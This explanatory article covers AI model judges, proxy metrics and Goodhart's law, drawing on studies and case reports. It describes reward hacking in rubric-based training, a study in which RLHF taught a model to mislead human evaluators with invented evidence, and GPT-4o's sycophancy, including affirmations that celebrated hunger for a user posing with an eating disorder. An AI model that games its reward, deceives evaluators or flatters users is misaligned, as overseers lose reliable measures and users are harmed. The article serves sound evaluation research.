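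### A panel compared with clinicians

Including models from several companies made the ranking more stable, but the panel could still be too lenient. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, rated 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them or what the judges decided. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the replies and the other 70%. The four judges' acceptance rates ranged from 66% to 84%.

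Pooling the judges didn't clearly improve their agreement with the clinicians. The table shows the stricter clinician's agreement (kappa) with the judges under several ways of using them.

| Rule for accepting a reply | Kappa | Accepted against the clinician's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 accepts it | 0.26 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 accepts it | 0.55 | 9 |
| At least two of four judges accept it | 0.30 | 16 |
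| At least three of four accept it | 0.39 | 12 |
| All four accept it | 0.56 | 8 |

It is too early to conclude that every panel should require a unanimous vote. With only 50 replies, the margins of error overlap widely, and Afrasyab added this comparison after planning the study. With the more lenient clinician, requiring unanimity did slightly worse than using Grok alone.

The judges' errors were correlated. The stricter clinician rejected 24 replies, of which GPT-5.5 accepted 17, Claude 16, Gemini 12 and Grok nine. All four judges accepted eight of the 24, whereas we would expect about two if their errors were independent. The stricter clinician accepted only 74% of the replies that all four judges accepted.

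The judges may not have been wrong each time. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, and the more lenient one accepted 84% of the replies that all four judges accepted. The task was also sometimes odd. Of the 33 different prompts in this sample, 24 stopped mid-word, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help, where expressing medical uncertainty may not be the right response.

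### Weighting the judges

A panel can also give some judges more influence than others. The method of Xu and colleagues estimates how discerning each judge is from the comparisons alone, without human labels. They used ten model judges to rank 20 older chatbots, then compared the result with a ranking based on human votes. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.9955 with weights and 0.9699 when every judge counted equally. It is calculated from the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks:

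$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For 20 models, the two correlations correspond to sums of squared rank differences of 6 and 40. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours would give a sum of 6, so the weighted ranking was very close to the human one.

This test was fairly easy because the models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Xu and colleagues also point out that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most people at the time would have put it. But GPT-4 led the runner-up by only 0.003, and each score had a margin of error of about 0.2, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

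The method assumes that judgements are independent once it has accounted for the models' scores and each judge's discernment. If seven of the ten judges favoured long answers, the method would probably treat length as part of quality and give the other three judges less weight. Weighting can reduce the influence of a judge that answers almost at random, but it can't detect an error that most of the panel shares.

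### Checking one correlate against another

Xu and colleagues checked their ranking against votes, which are themselves only a correlate of most of the qualities an evaluator might care about. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with users' votes, and the votes correlate at 0.6 with how much readers understand. It is tempting to conclude that the judge also measures understanding fairly well. But if the two known correlations are $a$ and $b$, the unknown correlation $c$ can lie anywhere in the range

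$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.48 ± 0.48, so the judge's correlation with understanding could be anything from 0 to 0.96. At 0, the judge would predict only the part of the votes unrelated to understanding, such as voters' preference for headings.

Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on Reddit upvotes. It predicted upvotes fairly well, but other readers only slightly preferred the stories it ranked highest to those it ranked lowest. Success at predicting a proxy such as upvotes can therefore overstate how well a judge measures the target, so the evaluator has to compare the judge directly with the target at least once, even if only on a small sample.

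### Scorers trained on experts' choices

A model judge usually works from a written rubric, but some criteria are hard to put into words, as the capped humour criteria suggest. An alternative is to train a scorer on experts' choices. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used AI-written passages that professional writers had edited to train writing-quality reward models to score the edited version of each passage higher.

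They tested the scorers on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. Their best scorer chose the preferred text 74% of the time, while most general-purpose models they tried did little better than chance. They also had a model write several revisions of a draft and let the scorer choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred the scorer's choice 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point.

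The second test is more convincing because a model wrote all the revisions, so the scorer couldn't use authorship to identify the better one. In the training data, the better text is the one a professional writer has edited, so a scorer could do well by detecting typical AI phrases without recognising good prose. This is the same problem as predicting votes from length. In the second test, the scorer could still have chosen the version with the fewest AI phrases, but its choices matched the writers' preferences, so they reflected something the writers cared about.

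The scorer is meant to predict experts' preferences, which may differ from the public's. General readers and trained writers disagreed about prompted AI prose in the blind comparisons. An evaluator should compare the scorer's results with what patients prefer or understand before using it for a hospital leaflet. Developers should do the same kind of check before using it as a reward in training.

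### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

An imperfect judge can still be useful if the evaluator measures its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a general way to do this in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The evaluator has the judge score a large set of $N$ responses and has people rate a random sample of $n$ of them. The estimate is the judge's average score over the large set plus the average difference between the human ratings $Y$ and the judge's scores $f$ in the sample:

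$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

For example, suppose a hospital's chatbot has written 10,000 explanations, and a judge rates 78% of them as clear. The hospital picks 200 at random and shows each one to a patient, with these results:

| | Patient: clear | Patient: unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: clear | 110 | 42 |
| Judge: unclear | 6 | 42 |

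In this sample, the judge rates 152 explanations (76%) as clear and the patients rate 116 (58%) as clear. The judge's rate is 18 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 explanations is 78 − 18, or 60%. Its 95% margin of error is about 6.4 points, compared with 6.8 if the hospital had used only the 200 patients' ratings.

The judge therefore adds very little precision here. Rearranging the formula shows why, and also how to do better:

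$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the same estimate as before. It adds two points to the patients' 58% because the judge's scores suggest that the sample was slightly less clear than the full set. The patients' ratings set the overall level, and the judge's scores only correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set. If the judge's scores are noisy, the hospital should use a smaller $\lambda$. The best value in this example is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 59% with a margin of error of 5.9 points.

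With the best $\lambda$ and a very large set of judge scores, $n$ human ratings are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ratings, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.52, so the 200 ratings are worth about 273. At a correlation of 0.9 they would be worth more than 1,000.

For matters of taste, a single person's ratings are usually too unreliable to allow such a high correlation. With a reliability of 0.3, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.3, and 200 ratings are equivalent to at most 286. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a related limit for questions with correct answers in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

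The correction also works only for averages. The hospital can use it to estimate that about 60% of the explanations are clear to patients, but not to identify which ones. If the hospital had used votes instead of patients' ratings, the corrected estimate would have reflected whatever the voters liked, including length.

To compare two chatbots, the hospital needs a random sample of patients' ratings for each, because the judge may be more lenient towards one of them. In Afrasyab's study, a single correction for GPT-5.5's general leniency would have left its own replies with an advantage of about 11 points. The hospital also needs a new sample whenever a developer updates either chatbot, since the judge may make different mistakes on the new responses.

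## Optimisation experiments: when a measure becomes a training target

The hospital used its model judge only to estimate how many explanations patients would find clear. A developer can use the judge to improve the chatbot, either by keeping the highest-scoring of several responses or by training the chatbot to write high-scoring ones. Either way, the judge's scores determine which responses patients see. The judge may agree with patients much less about these high-scoring responses, even if it agreed with them about ordinary ones.

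### Picking the best of 16

A response's score $s$ has three parts:

$$s = q + b + \epsilon$$

Here $q$ is the response's quality, $b$ is bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Bias is the judge's consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length, while noise changes each time the judge scores the response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three parts.

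Suppose that the parts are independent and normally distributed, and that the scores correlate with quality at 0.5. The chatbot writes 16 responses to the same question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so that is how far the winner's score exceeds the average. To get the gain in quality, we multiply by the correlation:

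$$0.5 \times 1.77 \approx 0.88$$

A gain of 0.88 standard deviations is useful, since a response at that level is better than about 81% of the others. But a developer who took the score at face value would expect twice that gain. Picking the best of 1,000 responses would raise the gain on the score to 3.24 standard deviations and the gain in quality to 1.62. Under these assumptions, choosing from more responses always helps, but each additional response adds less.

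Reducing the noise in a judge's scores improves the quality of the winner, but it also increases the effect of the judge's bias. With a correlation of 0.5, quality accounts for a quarter of the variance in the scores. Suppose that a preference for length accounts for another quarter and noise for the remaining half. The winner is then 0.88 standard deviations above average in both quality and length. If the developer removes the noise by averaging many scores for each response, the correlation with quality rises to 0.71, and the gains in quality and length both rise to 1.25 standard deviations.

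### When rare errors are very large

Very large errors hardly ever occur in a normal distribution but are much more common in a heavy-tailed one, where they can erase the gain from selection.

A hypothetical judge ranks 99% of responses perfectly. The other 1% have an irrelevant feature that raises their scores enormously, by a different amount each time. Given two random responses, this judge picks the better one 99% of the time. A validation sample of 50 responses would probably contain none with the feature.

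Now the developer picks the best of $n$ responses. If none of them has the feature, the winner is the best response. Otherwise, the winner is the response with the largest error, and its quality is just average. Multiplying the chance that none has the feature by the gain in that case gives the average gain in quality:

| Responses | Chance that none has the feature | Gain if none has it | Average gain in quality |
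|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.77 | 1.50 |
| 25 | 78% | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.51 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3.24 | 0.00 |

Beyond about 25 responses, the winner's score keeps rising but its quality falls. With 1,000 responses, the developer might as well choose at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the harm is slight. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

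Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extended this argument to training in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which increases as the two versions' responses differ more. Kwa and his co-authors proved that loosening the penalty allows quality to rise without limit when errors are light-tailed, but that with heavy-tailed errors a model can achieve an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the original. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so heavy tails may not explain the failures seen so far.

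### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where a target is something people try to maximise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises a paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four ways this can happen:

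- In the regressional case, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the highest score also picks luck. The best of 16 responses is an example.
- In the extremal case, optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. Explanations of 200 words may be clearer than explanations of 50, but that doesn't make 3,000 words clearer still.
- In the causal case, changing the correlate doesn't change the goal. Well-informed responses may be longer because they contain more information, but padding a response adds no information.
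- In the adversarial case, the system being measured manipulates the measure.

The regressional case is the easiest to handle. A developer who knows the correlation can lower the expected gain from 1.77 to 0.88, and the response with the highest score still has the highest expected quality. The extremal case is harder to anticipate because developers can't detect it from ordinary responses.

Training a chatbot on a measure is riskier than using the measure to pick from a few responses. The best of 16 responses is one the chatbot could have written anyway, and a validation sample probably contained others like it. Training changes what the chatbot writes, so after thousands of steps it may produce responses unlike any that people have checked.

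### Two curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels.

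They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ responses or by reinforcement learning, in which the model becomes more likely to write responses like its high-scoring ones. As optimisation continued, the proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores peaked and then fell.

For picking the best of $n$, the gain in gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

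where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where all the optimisation has achieved nothing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has $\log d$ in place of the last $d$.

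Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Selecting on normally distributed noise would have slowed the gold score's rise but could not have reversed it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal case, in which the responses no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on.

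Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons. They treat responses as random draws from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, and prove that the gain in quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response could answer the prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop early.

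The gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, $M$. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. The experiments covered that range and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The highest gold score was close to linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

In both studies the gold score comes from a model, so the curves show only how a proxy departs from the labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller chooses a response that merely looks right, but their experiment does not measure this difference.

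### Length and persuasion

Voters tend to favour longer responses, so a reward model trained on their votes can learn to reward length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early study of how length relates to reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. Gao and colleagues also mention that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

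A human evaluator can fail in the same way as a reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used 150 hours of human evaluation to compare people's verdicts on a model's answers with the known correct answers, before and after RLHF. After training, the model was no better at the task, but people approved its wrong answers more often. On question-answering tasks, it had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments.

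This effect was unintended. Training rewarded whatever won people's approval, which usually goes with accuracy, but people can't check everything. The researchers could detect the problem because the questions had correct answers. If the same thing happened with advice or prose, the approval rate would rise and researchers would have no answer key to check it against.

### Training on rubrics

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models for open-ended tasks. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "mentions when to see a doctor". A model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Splitting quality into specific criteria makes the reward easier to inspect, but three studies from 2026 found that models still learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

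Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science prompts. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, checked the results. On the model's responses before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on about 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both fields.

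Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two-thirds of the apparent improvements were ones that no panel member accepted. This share may have risen partly because the model had already made the easy genuine improvements. The training judge made similar kinds of mistake throughout. It accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as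 often.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the training more closely. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, graded the model's responses to prompts from a separate benchmark. Claude cost 20 times as much, so they didn't use it as the judge for training.

On the medical benchmark, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, Claude's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same two curves for reward models.

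### The stronger judge is also a correlate

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude "is not ground truth". They argue that the decline is still informative, because a judge that was always too strict by the same amount would lower every score equally and so couldn't cause a decline. But a judge's bias can also depend on the text. If Claude marked responses down for headings more than doctors do, its scores would fall as the model used more headings, even if doctors thought the responses were as good as before.

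The responses themselves suggest that the decline was real. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every response to the science prompts hit the length limit. It is less clear when the decline began or how large it was.

Two judges who share a rubric can also share its omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having their panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical prompts by the stronger judge. With the rubric in front of them, the panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7:

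| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. It is easy to list the facts a medical answer should include, but nobody can list all the ways it could be misleading or tedious. During training, the responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the link between the rubrics' balance and these changes is only a correlation, since they didn't train on rubrics with a different balance. They also trained each version only once.

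The judgements without a rubric may also be wrong. The three panel members had matched human experts fairly well on individual criteria, but this doesn't show that their overall preferences match a doctor's or a patient's. The doctor in the antibiotics example preferred the longer response because it listed symptoms. Doctors might also accept some wordiness in exchange for completeness, though probably not the false claims.

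An outside benchmark doesn't settle the question if it has the same bias. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the stronger judge kept rising until the end of training. But about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to criteria that reward a response for including something.

### Which biases training finds first

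A real judge has many biases, and nobody knows the true quality of the responses. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to a judge. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the response had a particular feature. They tried four features (certain words, a fixed format, a tone of blessing, and self-praise) on two sets of prompts, one medical and one testing instruction-following. They trained Qwen3-4B separately for each of the eight combinations.

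In six of the eight, the model learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score stalled or fell. This began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. To explain the timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio between the feature and good responses over the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in good responses than in bad ones.

On the instruction-following prompts, the model began exploiting features with higher odds ratios earlier: certain words (odds ratio 1.09) at step 116, the fixed format (0.86) at step 301, and self-praise (0.53) at step 478. The order was the same on the medical prompts, again following the odds ratios. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but there is a plausible explanation. If a feature often occurs in good responses, training on quality makes it more common, which gives the model more chances to learn that the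 feature alone earns a reward.

Evaluators who choose a correlate because it tracks quality well in ordinary text may therefore be choosing the one that a model learns to exploit soonest.

The damage also showed up in some other tests. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares pairs of responses, the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some habits the models had learned also raised their scores from that judge.

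The experiment is artificial in some ways. The bonus was large and either present or absent, whereas a real bias may be slight and vary with the text. The ordinary score also came from a model judge that had its own biases.

### Stopping early

The simplest use of a held-out measure is to decide when to stop optimising. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's scores peaked much earlier than the training judge's score, which was highest at or near the end and so could not be used to decide when to stop.

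They also found a sign that requires no second judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed. A shrinking difference means the model is learning to write the same responses without the rubric as with it. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. This measure takes little computation, but it shows only how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't detect problems with what the rubric leaves out.

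A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with use. If a developer compares 16 versions of a chatbot on the same quiz and releases the winner, the winner's score overstates its quality for the same reason that the top score among 16 responses does. The developer needs a new quiz to find out how good the released version is.

### Random subsets of criteria

Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of it at each training step. Their method has three steps:

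1. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The program randomly drops some of the criteria and scores all 16 responses on those that remain.
3. Training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely.

A trick that satisfies only one criterion now earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing. A response that is good in many ways does well on almost any subset. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model, with the late average covering steps 400 to 600:

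| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria made the decline smaller but hardly changed the best score. On the science prompts, a developer who trained on the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have had a model scoring 67.5, compared with a late average of 57.4 with half the criteria dropped. The best scores are slightly inflated because each is the highest of about 30 measurements, but this can't account for a 10-point gap. Dropping criteria is therefore most useful to a developer who has no held-out judge or can't use one often.

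Overlapping criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and the program drops each one independently half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to half the time, which improved Claude's scores further in both fields and at every model size.

Dropping criteria from a rubric cannot make it penalise something that the full rubric doesn't cover. If no criterion covers padding, for example, the model can pad its responses without penalty, however many criteria the program drops.

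### Repairing the rubric

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such omissions before training starts. They prompt a language model to write a bad response that still meets every criterion, confirm the fault, and revise the rubric to catch it. They repeat this for up to seven rounds. In one of their examples, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer was Paris, so a response that placed Paris in Asia received full marks.

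They tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs, with one response in each pair known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did better in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Most of the nine sets concern knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code or safety, where people can agree on faults more easily than in prose. Using one model for all three jobs is also a weakness. A model that can't detect tedious writing won't deliberately write a tedious attack or confirm that one is faulty. A writing teacher could check for faults instead, at least for a sample of the rubrics.

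### Fresh human judgements

Developers can also collect new human judgements during training and use them to retrain the reward model, which then learns about the kind of response that the model now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides the same amount of training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

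$$\beta d \log k$$

so going from one round to four adds about $1.4\,\beta d$. This is a prediction that assumes each round behaves like the first, and they didn't test it. According to the formula, fresh data reduces the harm from unfamiliar responses but not the part of the score that is luck.

Fresh judgements also don't help if the new judges have the same weakness as the old ones. If neither group can spot invented evidence, both will approve it. The final check therefore has to measure something other than approval. A hospital that trains its chatbot on clarity ratings could use its patient quiz as the final check and keep the results out of training.

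### A gain in creative writing

There is no such quiz for a short story, but *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model improved its own fiction without human feedback or a stronger teacher.

The experiment was based on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B judged eight stories written by the model in training, comparing them two at a time. Each story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The judge began with one criterion, such as plot, and received another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always had half the weight.

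They chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but a model's ratings of their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. This is another case of over-optimisation, which the method is meant to avoid by changing the goal before the decline begins.

Three stronger models then compared the trained model's stories with the original model's and also scored them on a rubric:

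| Judge | Trained model preferred | Rubric score before | Rubric score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 51.2 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.2% | 40.8 | 40.0 |

Claude usually preferred the new stories in comparisons but scored them 0.8 points lower, a drop that may be noise. A developer would have reported a success or concluded that training achieved nothing, depending on whether they had only Claude's comparisons or only its ratings.

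On this evidence alone, it would be hard to say what had improved, because the model that judged during training and the models that judged afterwards could favour the same kind of prose, as general readers and chatbots seem to. Agreement between three companies' models makes a quirk of one company's models a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make a preference shared by all of them less likely.

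Motwani and colleagues therefore also asked three professional annotators to compare 500 pairs of stories each. The annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If there were no ties, that corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.53, somewhat higher than among the experts who applied the creativity tests to stories. The annotators had no part in the training, so their verdict is a held-out measure and good evidence that the model learned something besides how to score well with its own judge.

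What the trained model learned is less certain. It was compared with a weak model, and on a separate benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, it still lost 60% of the time to an untrained model twice its size. The annotators compared the new stories only with the original model's, so the evidence that changing the criteria works better than training on a fixed rubric comes only from model judges. On the same benchmark, a version that used comparisons but kept the whole rubric throughout beat the original model 69.6% of the time, and the full method beat it 73.9% of the time, so comparing stories in pairs may account for most of the gain.

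Professional annotators may also judge prose differently from the writers who objected to the overcooked spaghetti. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that general readers liked prompted AI prose that trained writers rejected, and a model could win over annotators by moving towards such prose. Motwani and colleagues could test this by showing the same 500 pairs to a panel of trained writers.

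## Case reports: GPT-4o, Llama 4 and GPT-5.2

In the training experiments, researchers set up a second judge in advance to check the first. Companies that release chatbots to the public don't always have one. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI or Meta had good results for a model, and then users noticed a problem with it. The explanations for these problems come mostly from the companies, and outsiders can't repeat the training to check them.

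### GPT-4o: user feedback in the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

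OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. The update's other changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

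An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. A patient insists that antibiotics always cure his colds. The main reward signal scores a response that corrects him two points higher than one that agrees with him. One change to the training adds 1.2 points to the agreeable response, which still scores 0.8 points lower. A second change would have the same effect on its own. With both changes, the agreeable response scores 0.4 points higher, and training makes the model more likely to agree.

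OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model without the thumbs data would test it, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.
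- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model.
- Expert testers inside the company spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

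OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later described this as the wrong call. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both. The expert testers' impressions were closer to a held-out measure.

It is less obvious why users complained about a model that users had liked in the test. An average can hide a few very bad conversations, and flattery may be pleasant at first but tiresome after a week. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, favours something like the second explanation. In it, OpenAI says it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it won't help if they keep enjoying the flattery while it leads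 them into bad decisions.

The blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this first post "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. In the second post, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good.

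This case doesn't show that companies should trust their testers' hunches over their A/B tests. OpenAI wrote about this update because it failed, and companies have less reason to write about releases that went well. Suppose a company releases 20 updates, two of them bad, and its testers feel uneasy about both. Their hunches would be right only two times in 11 if they also felt uneasy about nine of the 18 good updates, but two times in three if they felt uneasy about just one. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT by then, but OpenAI describes the testers' doubts about only this one.

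### Llama 4: a score for a different model

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for an "experimental chat version" of the model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

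Users noticed the difference within days. Interconnects' *Llama 4* mentions that many people found the model behaved very differently on Arena than on other services. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena added the released version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

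Meta told *The Verge* that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and attributed the uneven quality people saw to services that were still setting the model up. That could explain why the released version behaved differently from one service to another, but the model on Arena was a separate version. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's summary of the interview, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was criticising a company he was about to leave, but Meta's own announcement supports him on this point.

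The score of 1417 may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but developers could learn little from it about the model they could download. Part of the experimental version's appeal came from its length and formatting, since it fell from second place to fifth once Arena adjusted for them. The fall to 32nd is harder to interpret. The Decoder notes that the gaps between models were often marginal and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so 30 places may represent a smaller difference in votes than it seems.

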